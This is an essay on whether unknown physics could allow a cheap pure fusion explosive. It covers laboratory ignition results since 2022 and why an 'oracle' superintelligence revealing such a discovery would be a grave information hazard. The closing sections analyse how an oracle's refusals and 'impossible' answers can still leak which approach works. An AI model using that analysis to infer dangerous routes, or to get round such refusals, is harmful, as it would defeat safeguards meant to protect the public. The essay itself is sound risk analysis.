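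Life on Earth had more protection than the margin of 1.6. That margin applied at around 100 billion degrees, while a fission bomb heats air to millions. All the air within a radius of 57 metres would have had to reach the higher temperature, because the helium nuclei from the fusions travel about that far before they give up their energy. By the blog post's estimate, the first bomb fell short of heating that much air by a factor of about 100 million. X-rays would also cool the air faster by picking up extra energy from the hot electrons on their way out.

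The report's abstract called a chain reaction in air impossible, but its conclusion said only that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. The report mentioned a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way that it had not modelled. It also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might have catastrophic effects worldwide. Because the argument was complicated and the experimental basis poor, it called more work highly desirable.

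In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions, without telling the experimenters why. Fusion turned out to be less likely than the report had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke write that the worry still continued throughout the testing programme, because bombs became up to a few thousand times more powerful and some tests took place under water, which is denser than air and contains more hydrogen. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at Livermore examined what would make an ocean burn. The water would have to contain twenty times as much deuterium as it does, and starting the burn would take an explosion of 20 million megatons.

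Wiescher and Langanke think physicists in July 1945 could not call ignition impossible, because they had no measured rates. The blog post says they had already found the risk to be zero with reasonable certainty, but it relies heavily on a report written afterwards, so it probably makes the wartime case look tidier than it was. Still, a physicist doesn't need a measured rate if a safe upper limit will do, and the size of a nucleus gave a rough limit.

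In a later interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and no basis for calculating one. He asked Bethe about the figure in 2000. Bethe replied, through a colleague, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe's answer is more convincing, because the report only compares energies.

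### What such a calculation can miss

The atmospheric calculation was trustworthy because the physicists who made it exaggerated every danger they knew about, but that method does not protect against a danger missing from the model. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test released the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the predicted 5 million. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider safety, recounts that the prediction was wrong because the model left out a nuclear reaction. Some of the best weapon physicists in the world made this mistake about their own device, and no new law of nature was involved.

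Kent writes that physicists can dismiss a feared effect by showing either that it contradicts well-established physics or that people would almost certainly have noticed its consequences. Physicists reviewing the safety of a new collider on Long Island used both arguments around 2000, when some members of the public feared it might start a runaway reaction in ordinary matter. They argued that cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

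The Moon's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. The reviewers first said that limits as loose as 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin, but withdrew such remarks after Kent objected. Kent calculates that even their revised limit of 1 in 100,000 allowed an expected 60,000 deaths. He stresses that these were upper limits, not estimates of the actual risk, and the reviewers thought the theoretical arguments were sufficient by themselves. But the limits also depended on assumptions about how the hypothetical reaction would behave, and nobody could say how likely those assumptions were to hold.

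Evidence from nature is even weaker against a weapon, because people can deliberately create conditions that nature does not. The Moon's survival would not have ruled out the atomic bomb, which needs a concentrated mass of fissile material that does not assemble naturally. Even a careful calculation in 1933, when Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy, could not have included fission, because nobody had discovered it yet.

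Undiscovered physics could allow a new explosive without breaking any known law. Energy would still be conserved, so the explosive would have to release energy that matter already holds or that someone had put in first, as with antimatter. Ordinary matter holds plenty of energy. The hydrogen in seawater does not fuse because its nuclei repel one another, but muons can bring nuclei close enough to fuse without high temperatures. Muons fail as an energy source because they take a lot of energy to make, they decay quickly, and fusion makes no new ones. Those limits are measured properties of muons rather than laws that every process must obey, so an unknown process might not share them. No calculation based only on known particles and reaction rates can exclude such a process.

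Physicists have spent decades colliding particles and watching what cosmic rays do to ordinary matter, so they would probably have noticed by now any effect that was both strong and easy to set off. An undiscovered effect is more likely to be very weak, very rare or dependent on conditions that have not yet occurred in nature or in any laboratory.

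## Laboratory ignition since 2022 and what it changes

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, the laser at the centre of the test-ban dispute, ignited fusion fuel without a fission explosion. American and Soviet weapon scientists had tried to do this since the 1950s. The facility has since nearly tripled the most energy it has released in one shot, and a private company is building a machine that it expects to release more than ten times that record.

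### From 3 megajoules to 8.6

Laser-fusion researchers say a target has ignited when it releases more fusion energy than the laser delivers to it. The ratio of fusion energy to laser energy is called the target gain, and it was about 1.5 in an experiment at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) on 5 December 2022. Kritcher (2023), in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, describes a burn that lasted 90 trillionths of a second at over 100 million degrees, more than five times the temperature at the centre of the sun.

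The table gives the main steps since then, with the near miss of 2021 and the planned upgrade for comparison.

| Date | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Target gain | Same energy in TNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 kg |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 | 0.75 kg |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 | 0.9 kg |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 kg |
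| April 2025 | 2.05 to 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 to 4.2 | 2 kg |
| Planned from 2032 | 2.6 | more than 30 | more than 11 | more than 7 kg |

The record dates from 7 April 2025, and no publicly reported shot since then has beaten it. Official figures for the shot differ slightly. *National Ignition Facility Update*, by the facility's director, Brunton (2026), gives a laser energy of 2.05 megajoules and a gain of 4.2, while the annual report of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives 2.08 megajoules and 4.13.

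Ignition is now repeatable, though the energy output varies a lot. The American Physical Society's *Lighting a Star on Earth* (2025) reports ten repeats, the latest in October 2025. Two shots in October 2023 produced 2.4 and 3.4 megajoules (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). Two months after the record, a shot with a similar target yielded only 2.4 megajoules, although the team had modified that target to test a new way of studying X-rays. Vincent Tang, who runs the laser programme, told users in February 2026 that ignition shots are "never going to be easy" (Evangelista, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*, 2026).

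Fusion output has grown far faster than laser energy. The 2021 shot released 25 times as much energy as the facility's 2018 record, according to *National Ignition Facility experiment puts researchers at threshold of fusion ignition* (Hall, 2021). The 2025 shot released about 160 times as much as the 2018 record, though laser energy rose by less than half between 2018 and 2025. Because the burn heats its own fuel, a small improvement near the ignition threshold can increase output greatly.

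The same steepness makes ignition hard to predict. In the 1960s John Nuckolls, a Livermore physicist, estimated that it would take about 1,000 joules of laser light. Kim Budil, Livermore's present director, told the Council on Foreign Relations that it took two million. Nuckolls had a pencil and very simple simulations, but much better computers did not solve the problem. In January 2012 the head of Livermore's fusion-energy programme predicted ignition by that October. Ignition took another ten years, and official reviewers concluded in the meantime that the simulations were of limited use for predicting what the laser would do.

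Livermore is testing an AI system that takes a designer's request in ordinary language, then sets up and runs thousands of simulations. This may well speed up the search for better experiments, but running more simulations will not help if they are wrong, and researchers still have to fire the laser to check them.

### The laser in 2026

At the start of 2026, the facility could not repeat its best shot because Livermore had lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 megajoules to 1.9. This was a precaution, as debris had been damaging the final optics, the last pieces of glass the light passes through. The new limit is only about 7 per cent below the energy used in the 2022 shot, but that difference matters near the ignition threshold. Brunton blames late funding of repairs that the laboratory knew it needed.

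Work began with the 32 worst-affected of the 192 beamlines. Brunton planned to finish those during the summer of 2026 and return to 2.05 megajoules, then decide in the following financial year whether 2.2 megajoules was safe. The remaining 160 beamlines will take several more years.

In April 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American warheads, approved a larger upgrade that would raise the laser energy to 2.6 megajoules. NNSA (2026) expects 20 per cent more laser energy to increase the fusion output by 300 per cent, which fits the laboratory's target of more than 30 megajoules. The upgraded laser should start work in 2032 if it is funded. Livermore hopes for a successor in the 2040s that would release over 200 megajoules, equivalent to about 48 kilograms of TNT.

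### Two kilograms of TNT

The record shot released as much energy as about 2 kilograms of TNT. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima released about ten million times more.

The shot released energy equivalent to about four and a half pounds of TNT. This exceeded the four-pound limit that the United States first proposed in the test-ban talks, but the American exemption for small contained pellets covered it.

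The comparison with TNT also makes the laser look more efficient than it is, because target gain excludes the electricity used to power it. Kritcher puts the energy drawn from the grid for the 2022 shot at more than 300 to 400 megajoules, roughly enough to charge a large electric car. If the 2025 shot drew about the same, the facility got back 2 or 3 per cent of the energy it used. This hardly matters for a laboratory, where electricity is cheap and the aim is to study the burn, but a bomb would have to carry its own energy supply.

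Fusion fuel already met two of the four conditions for a substitute for uranium and plutonium, those on stored energy and, at a price, supply. The facility has now shown that a small amount of fuel can meet the third by reacting before it flies apart. The fourth condition is that the trigger must use less energy than the reaction releases. The reaction released more energy than the laser light delivered, but less than the electricity used to power the laser.

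None of the four conditions covers the size of the trigger, because a single neutron is enough to start a chain reaction in uranium. For fusion, the trigger's size is the main difficulty. The only trigger that has worked, other than a fission bomb, fills a building as big as a sports stadium.

### Pacific Fusion

The next large step may come from Pacific Fusion, a company founded in California in 2023, which broke ground in August 2026 on a $1 billion campus in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Its machine will ignite fuel with pulses of electricity. According to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion secures key licence for New Mexico campus* (2026), the company is aiming for bursts of more than 100 megajoules, the energy of about 24 kilograms of TNT. By 2030 it wants to reach "net facility gain", meaning more fusion energy than the machine had stored at the start. This is much harder than reaching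 target gain, and nobody has done it.

Even this would not make the machine a power station. Dinneen (2026), in *Fusion energy's pivot to nuclear weapons*, points out that the machine isn't designed to generate electricity, and that a power station would have to reload and fire about once a second, which no one knows how to do. The company's first customer may be the American nuclear weapons programme, which could lease or buy the machine.

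On 25 August, the day of the groundbreaking, the company signed a memorandum of understanding with the NNSA. NNSA (2026) describes it as a framework for working together and a first step, and any project or funding would need a separate agreement, though some of the coverage made it sound like a weapons contract. But the interest is plainly mutual. Two former directors of Sandia, the weapons laboratory a short drive from the site, wrote in July that commercial fusion and maintaining warheads depend on the same technologies. Dinneen also found another start-up, Fuse Energy, which mentions on its website the "massive revenue" from testing the effects of nuclear weapons.

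In November, New Mexico's environment department licensed Pacific Fusion to possess and use tritium, the first such licence it has given a private fusion company. Such a licence deals with radiation safety, which means keeping the tritium contained and disposing of the waste. The temporary ban on tritium that Jones, Kidder and von Hippel proposed for certain non-laser experiments never became policy.

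The machine also raises the treaty question that the Clinton administration left open. It will use neither lasers nor particle beams, so it presumably falls under the undefined "similar experiments". At 100 megajoules, each burst would equal more than 50 pounds of TNT, well above the 30 pounds that already worried Zerriffi.

### Testing a warhead's parts

In a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in part in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), Heather Somerville describes the Albuquerque plant as meant to help America win a nuclear arms race. It would do so by exposing weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. This is not a step towards a fusion bomb, though it is easy to misread as one.

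In one such test, at the National Ignition Facility on 1 October 2025, Livermore took a few grams of plutonium from the cores of two warheads, an old W87-0 and a newly made W87-1, and sealed them in a double container. A shot of 3.6 megajoules then exposed the samples to fast neutrons. Researchers examined them afterwards to learn how the new warhead would withstand radiation from another nuclear explosion nearby, which it might encounter on its way to a target.

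A test like this needs very little energy, because the sample can sit close to the source. The intensity of radiation falls with the square of the distance, so a sample one metre from a small source receives as much as it would 100 metres from a source 10,000 times stronger, ignoring what the air absorbs. A weapon, by contrast, must reach its target and do damage far from where it goes off. Pacific Fusion's machine will consist of 156 linked modules, each the size of a shipping container, and a burst from it would release no more energy than a few suitcases of ordinary explosive.

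A wind tunnel is a fair comparison. Air forces need wind tunnels to develop aircraft, but no one expects a wind tunnel to fly.

These machines still matter for nuclear weapons, but at present they help preserve warheads that contain plutonium, not replace them with pure fusion bombs. Dinneen quotes a Sandia researcher who expects high fusion yields to help with future changes to warhead designs, and Somerville reports that the Trump administration has dropped earlier restrictions on developing new warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Anyone worried about an arms race therefore has good reason to follow fusion research in Albuquerque.

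### How the forecasts of the 1990s turned out

The Natural Resources Defense Council warned in 1995 that the laser might not ignite anything. That looked like the best forecast for thirteen years after the facility opened in 2009, until the laser achieved ignition in 2022. Its shots have still not released the energy its builders hoped for, equivalent to tens of kilograms of TNT, and even the 2032 upgrade is expected to reach only about 7 kilograms.

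Makhijani and Zerriffi expected a demonstration of ignition to create pressure for a pure fusion weapon. Four years later there is no public sign of an American programme to build one, though such a programme would be secret, and four years is not long. The visible pressure is for more fusion energy to study existing kinds of warhead. They also feared that other countries would follow and be hard to stop. According to the NNSA, Livermore's laser was still the only facility to have achieved ignition as of April 2026.

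They were closer to the truth about knowledge spreading. Dinneen reports that some leading researchers have left the national laboratories for fusion start-ups, which pay better and offer the chance to work on climate change instead of bombs. Their knowledge of ignition is therefore no longer confined to government laboratories, but this doesn't show that it would help someone build a weapon.

The Department of Energy's judgement that the proliferation risks were "manageable" has held up so far. So has Zerriffi's concession that nobody could turn such a laser into a deliverable weapon, and the upgrade will add more glass to an already enormous machine. The department also expected the facility to support the test ban, and the United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. But it did so without ignition for the first thirty years, so ignition can't have made that restraint possible.

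Jones, Kidder and von Hippel saw no immediate danger of a militarily attractive weapon, and 28 years later no such weapon is publicly known. They also thought some fusion research was extremely unlikely to lead to cheap electricity. Investors have now bet a great deal of money against that view, but no fusion power station exists. Bethe was right that the American laboratories were the most likely to succeed, at least at ignition.

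### Why pure fusion is not ruled out

The December 2022 shot showed that people can ignite fusion fuel without a fission explosion. According to Kritcher's slides, nothing fundamental limits the target gain to below 1 in a laboratory. Anyone arguing that a pure fusion weapon is impossible now needs a reason that applies to weapons but not to lasers, and no known law of physics gives one.

The shot did much less to show that such a weapon is practical. In the earlier illustration, the failed Cold War search left even odds between a practical route that needs later tools and no practical route at all. Suppose laboratory ignition was certain to come if a route exists, and 80 per cent likely if none does. Achieving ignition then moves the odds to 5 to 4 in favour of a route. If ignition was only 50 per cent likely without a route, the odds become 2 to 1. The shift is modest because someone who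 doubts that a portable weapon can work had no particular reason to expect a stadium-sized laser to fail.

One objection is that the first nuclear reactor wasn't portable either. Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago weighed hundreds of tonnes and produced about half a watt when it first ran in December 1942. The first atomic bomb exploded 31 months later. If a fusion weapon without uranium or plutonium had followed the laboratory ignition of December 2022 as quickly, it would have appeared by July 2025.

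But physicists in 1942 knew why the pile was so big. It ran on natural uranium, and they had already calculated that a lump of nearly pure uranium-235 small enough to carry would explode. Most of the remaining work was the enormous task of producing the material. No comparable way to shrink a fusion device is publicly known. Fusion fuel is already pure, and no published calculation shows that a portable device could ignite it. There is reason to be cautious about any such calculation, because the first estimate of the laser energy needed was too low by a factor of 2,000.

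No known law of physics forbids a pure fusion weapon, but no workable route to one is publicly known. The American government's admission that its search had failed came 24 years before the first laboratory ignition, so it doesn't reflect anything weapon scientists have learned since.

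## Why such a discovery would be so dangerous in a superintelligent system's answer

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in his newspaper on 12 September and was so annoyed that he went for a walk. In Bostrom's retelling, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction during that walk.

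Rutherford sensibly argued that splitting nuclei with fast protons would lose energy overall, because a proton that split a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed. Physicists rule out muons and hafnium as explosives by similar reasoning. Rutherford had overlooked reactions that produce the particles that trigger them. Szilard realised that if one neutron could cause a reaction that released two, the reaction could grow by itself. He didn't know which element would do this, and nobody discovered fission until December 1938.

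Modern physicists have stronger grounds for their verdicts than Rutherford had for his, because they have checked whether reactions involving muons or hafnium could multiply and found that they could not. But their verdicts cover only known reactions, and a superintelligent AI might work out others. *Thinking inside the box* uses the name "oracle AI" for a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. This restriction stops the AI from building anything itself, but a person could still use a correct answer to build a weapon.

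### A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He wants to keep this secret, but few other physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret. The real Szilard did ask colleagues not to publish work on fission. He had some success, but some of them wanted to see their papers in print or thought openness was sacred.

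Suppose the American government then bans nuclear physics outside its own laboratories. Physicists who lose their jobs wonder what the secret is, and some of them work it out. Spies and careless employees leak it, and foreign scientists discover it independently. Bostrom points out that if many people can each reveal a secret, someone almost certainly will. If 100 people know it and each has a 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. With 300 people, it is 95 per cent.

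The government could try to confiscate the ingredients instead, but metal and glass are everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance, without glass or electricity. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can make another bomb.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually draw a black ball that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's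 population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

"By default" refers to three features of the present world. States can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes planned in secret, no world authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this.

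The expected number of attackers is roughly

*N* × *w* × *a*

where *N* is the number of people in the world, *w* is the fraction willing to use such a weapon and *a* is the fraction of those who are able to make one. With 8 billion people and a *w* of one in a million, a bomb that anyone could make would have about 8,000 willing users. If only one willing person in 10,000 could make it, there would be fewer than one.

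Even 8,000 attacks might not kill 15 per cent of humanity directly. If each killed about 100,000 people, roughly the toll at Hiroshima, it would take about 12,000 attacks. But far fewer would empty the world's large cities and wreck its economy, so Bostrom's threshold for lost output would probably be reached first.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

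### The case for calling it the worst answer

Information about existing nuclear weapons is less dangerous than it might be, because anyone who has it still needs uranium or plutonium to build one. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, is an example. According to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), the cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with real scientific expertise, and its top leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. It bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium, but never built a nuclear weapon and used chemical and biological agents instead.

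If a bomb needed only common materials, the instructions would be the hardest thing to obtain. A single correct answer from a superintelligent system would let a weapons programme skip producing enriched uranium or plutonium, the step that limits such programmes and usually reveals them. Inspectors would have no fissile material to track, and governments would have no enrichment plant to monitor or bomb.

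The cost of the energy would not be much of a barrier either. An explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT releases a little over 4 trillion joules, or about 1.2 million kilowatt-hours. The physicist Michael Nielsen roughly estimates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that this much electricity costs on the order of $50,000 at a wholesale price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A large American thermonuclear bomb costs even less for the same energy, about $8,000 per 1,000 tonnes, because its fuel already stores the energy. Nuclear weapons are expensive mainly because of the industry needed to make them, and no known law of physics rules out a nuclear explosive that doesn't need such an industry.

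An answer would also be very hard to withdraw. Governments can lock up plutonium, but a text can be in thousands of places within minutes. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information, and distinguishes several kinds. Three of them apply here:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a capable developer needs. Merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it.
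- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something dangerous, even if it is already public.

An oracle that gave full instructions would create all three hazards. If it answered only "yes, this is possible", it would still create an idea hazard, perhaps a serious one. Weapon laboratories spent decades on pure fusion without knowing whether a practical route existed. Every government would learn from a reliable "yes" that the search was worth funding.

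Perhaps most troubling, nobody would have to ask for a weapon. Nielsen argues in his 2025 essay that a system built to find deep truths about nature will inevitably find related truths that are dangerous. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and the physicists of the 1920s could hardly have made those benefits possible without also making the weapons possible.

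Questions about energy are especially close to questions about explosives, because a new power source would have to meet every condition for a new explosive except releasing its energy quickly. An engineer who asked an oracle for a cheap new source of power could therefore receive much of the physics of a weapon.

This overlap is limited because many power sources can't release energy fast enough to make a bomb. Natural uranium can run a reactor but can't explode, and the same might be true of a new power source. The oracle might also be able to answer the energy question without revealing the dangerous part, but both it and anyone checking its answers would first have to recognise that part.

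A human discoverer has time to think. Szilard saw the danger of his idea years before anyone could use it, and Marek Karliner consulted colleagues before publishing his work on quarks. An oracle's answer might go straight to whoever asked, and the same system could answer thousands of other people that day. Even a responsible asker would face Szilard's dilemma about whom to tell.

Bostrom argues that the timing of such a discovery can matter even if people would eventually make it anyway, since a month's delay could help if each month without a defence carries a large risk. Nielsen adds that a superintelligence might find things that people would have taken centuries to discover or would never have discovered. In that case, the oracle would be the cause of the danger.

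### Intelligence cannot change a reaction rate

The most important limit on this argument is that an oracle can only report what is physically possible. Greater intelligence cannot make hafnium's chain reaction grow. A superintelligence could design a much better antimatter factory, but the factory would still have to supply all the energy that the antimatter later released. An honest oracle would agree with physicists that these schemes fail, unless it found a mistake in the measurements or the theory.

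The danger is therefore confined to what physicists have not ruled out, which includes a practical pure fusion weapon, if one is possible, and effects nobody has thought of. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) uses the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test to show that such effects can surprise experts. Nielsen describes the reaction that the bomb's designers misjudged as a deadly possibility "latent in nature" and asks what other such possibilities people have missed.

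Nielsen also imagines a planet where such a possibility goes unnoticed. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out most fires, and its sand is magnesium with a thin coating that stops it from reacting. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and could live there safely for thousands of years without learning that their world is flammable. But once they understand enough chemistry, one of them could make a little oxygen and a strong spark and set the sand alight. Magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so the fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example doesn't depend on the planet being real.

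People often reply that if an easy nuclear explosion were possible, it would already have happened by accident. This argument has some force for effects that need only a simple arrangement of a few common ingredients. It is much weaker for complicated arrangements, because random events would produce so few of them, while someone who understood the physics could skip almost all the wrong ones. For example, if an effect depended on getting 100 yes-or-no choices exactly right, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, and trying a billion every second since the Big Bang would have covered only about one in 3,000.

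But this reply also makes the discovery look less likely to be simple, because the easier an effect is to produce, the more likely it is that nature or a careless experimenter would have produced it already. The remaining possibility is something simple to make but hard to stumble upon, like the fire on Nielsen's planet. Such things can exist, and we have no good way to estimate how many there are.

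Confident experts are not much help either. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, called himself an expert in explosives and predicted that the atomic bomb would fail. Leahy had taught science at the American naval academy, but his experience with chemical explosives was no guide to chain reactions. The same caution applies to people who find a new kind of bomb obviously plausible. Nielsen thinks people's intuitions about this depend heavily on their training, and that physicists and chemists tend to expect more surprises from nature than economists do.

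### How easy would the weapon have to be?

A way to make nuclear weapons without uranium or plutonium might still need a large industry. The only laboratory fusion ignition so far took a laser the size of a stadium. Even if a superintelligence found a way to make the equipment ten times smaller, it would still be far beyond what one person could build.

Bostrom accepts that it matters a great deal how easy the weapon is to make. He contrasts a bomb that anyone could make in an afternoon with one that takes five semi-skilled people a year. The table adds a case in which only a state could build the weapon and one of his examples from biology.

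| What it would take | What it would produce | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One person, for an afternoon | A portable thermonuclear weapon | Devastation by default, according to Bostrom |
| Five semi-skilled people, for a year | One bulky bomb of a few thousand tonnes of TNT | Many more nuclear attacks, but perhaps not the devastation of civilisation |
| A state's industry, without uranium or plutonium | A weapon that nuclear inspectors are not set up to detect | More nuclear-armed states, though their factories might still be visible |
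| Five semi-skilled people, for a year | A pathogen that could kill billions | Devastation by default, according to Bostrom |

The third row is much less frightening than the first, but such an answer would still do harm. It would let a state avoid the controls on uranium and plutonium, and other states might not notice until late. Tests, unusual purchases and the movement of specialists could still reveal a programme. The damage to non-proliferation might then be serious, but no worse than if ordinary nuclear weapons spread to several more countries.

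This would therefore be the worst possible answer only if the weapon were both possible and easy to build. Everything known about fusion, antimatter and isomers suggests that getting a great deal of energy without fissile material is hard. That evidence can't rule out an unknown effect, but it is a reason to expect that most answers belong in the third row, if a weapon is possible at all.

### Would a pathogen be worse?

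The fourth row gives the best argument against calling a new nuclear explosive the most dangerous answer. A bomb destroys one place, and its maker has to build another bomb to destroy a second, whereas a pathogen spreads by itself. Five people might destroy part of a city with one bomb, but they could kill billions with the pathogen in Bostrom's example.

Nielsen agrees that easy nuclear weapons wouldn't directly threaten human extinction, though he thinks their use by rogue groups could lead to a large nuclear war. In *Which Future?* he says bioengineering has already made world-changing destruction plausibly available to smaller groups at much lower cost. Deadly, contagious diseases already exist, whereas nobody has shown that an easy nuclear explosive is possible. If danger means harm multiplied by probability, biology seems to me the greater worry.

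There is still a case for the nuclear answer. People can develop vaccines, filter air and detect outbreaks, which leave some time to respond. Nielsen compares these defenses to fire safety, on which the United States spent more than $300 billion a year by 2014. A nuclear explosion is over before anyone in the city can respond, and Bostrom suspects that no technology may ever fully protect against nuclear weapons.

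A bomb is also more useful to ordinary aggressors than a contagious disease, which may kill whoever releases it. They can aim a bomb, threaten an enemy with it or use it to demand money. More people might therefore want one, which would raise *w* in the formula above, although each attack would kill far fewer people than a successful pandemic.

How to make a cheap nuclear explosive from common materials may well be the worst thing an oracle could reveal about physics, but it could probably reveal something worse about another subject.

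### Proof in mathematics and experiment in physics

By December 2026 AI had made discoveries that few people expected so soon. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

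Alpöge's proof is a strong warning sign of AI's reasoning ability, but it is weaker evidence that AI can find a new explosive, because mathematicians can check a proof without leaving their computers. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. The proof is 17 million lines long, yet independent mathematicians reported the next day that several checking programs had found every step valid.

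Physicists have no such program for checking a claim about nature. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of equations, but only an experiment can show that the equations describe what happens. Even the Navier–Stokes result is about the equations, not water. Livermore's physicists had excellent computers and still predicted ignition ten years too early.

Better reasoning would certainly help with such a discovery. Karliner and Rosner found a new quark reaction by subtracting published masses, without a new experiment, and a superintelligence could examine far more published data than they did. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, also learned from public data, but experimenters had spent decades collecting it. No such collection would exist for an unknown nuclear effect unless existing measurements already contained traces of it.

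The need for experiments is a strong objection when the experiment is expensive, because the experiment itself becomes a chokepoint. An oracle might propose a pure fusion scheme that looked perfect on paper, but someone would have to build the machine to find out whether it worked. This would take money, specialists and probably several failures, and outsiders might notice.

The need for experiments is a much weaker objection to the case Bostrom worries about most. If a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery, testing it would require nothing more. The first person to try the instructions could verify them and commit an atrocity at the same time. The need for experiments therefore makes a difficult weapon harder to develop but gives little protection against an easy one, and the best protection there is that such a weapon may not exist.

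The Riemann proof also suggests that people might struggle to inspect an oracle's answers. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge tried to produce a version that humans could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the theorem is true but do not yet understand why. A physicist who received an equally long answer about energy could hardly be sure that it contained nothing dangerous. Other AI systems could help read it, but they would have to recognise a danger that no human had described.

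### Hanson's criticism

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, he wrote that he had not yet seen data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, who compared weapons using a published index of lethality. Sandberg found that the most lethal weapons had become enormously more powerful over time, but that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle and needed large teams to support them.

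This is good evidence against a steady trend but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, since no graph of bomb sizes before 1945 would have predicted Hiroshima. Sandberg's comparison also reflects the protection people now get from the cost of nuclear weapons and the large organisations they require. An easy nuclear explosive would remove that protection.

Hanson's other criticism is about policy, and I think it is stronger. He fears that unlikely but extreme scenarios will make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Bostrom concludes that a general defence against black balls would require extremely effective policing and strong global government, but it is just as easy to imagine a world government that becomes a permanent tyranny. Hanson doubts that anyone can weigh one remote catastrophe against the other, and complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of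 government without looking as hard for new dangers. Bostrom concedes that he says almost nothing about the downsides, because he thinks they are already well known.

Evidence is unlikely to settle the dispute soon. Nielsen points out that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers every technology that people might ever invent. He suggests asking how vulnerable the world is, instead of whether it is. That question is more useful for nuclear weapons, because the answer depends on how hard the remaining routes are and how well institutions could respond. It also allows modest precautions, since a developer need not accept Bostrom's case for mass surveillance to stop an oracle from answering certain questions.

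### What a refusal gives away

Even a refusal to answer can reveal information. Bostrom warns in *Information Hazards* that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

How much a questioner learns from a refusal depends on how often the oracle also refuses to discuss approaches that don't work. Suppose a questioner thinks an approach has a 1 per cent chance of working. The oracle always refuses to discuss approaches that work and, out of caution, also refuses to discuss 5 per cent of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the probability that this approach works from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. If the oracle refuses every such question, whether or not the approach works, the probability stays at 1 per cent.

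A truthful "impossible" also gives the questioner information. It would often be the safest answer, since it might persuade people to stop trying, but it also rules out an approach. If exactly one of 20 approaches works, a questioner who has been told "impossible" about 19 of them knows which one is left. If the oracle answers "impossible" for every dead end and refuses only when an approach works, its first refusal identifies the working approach.

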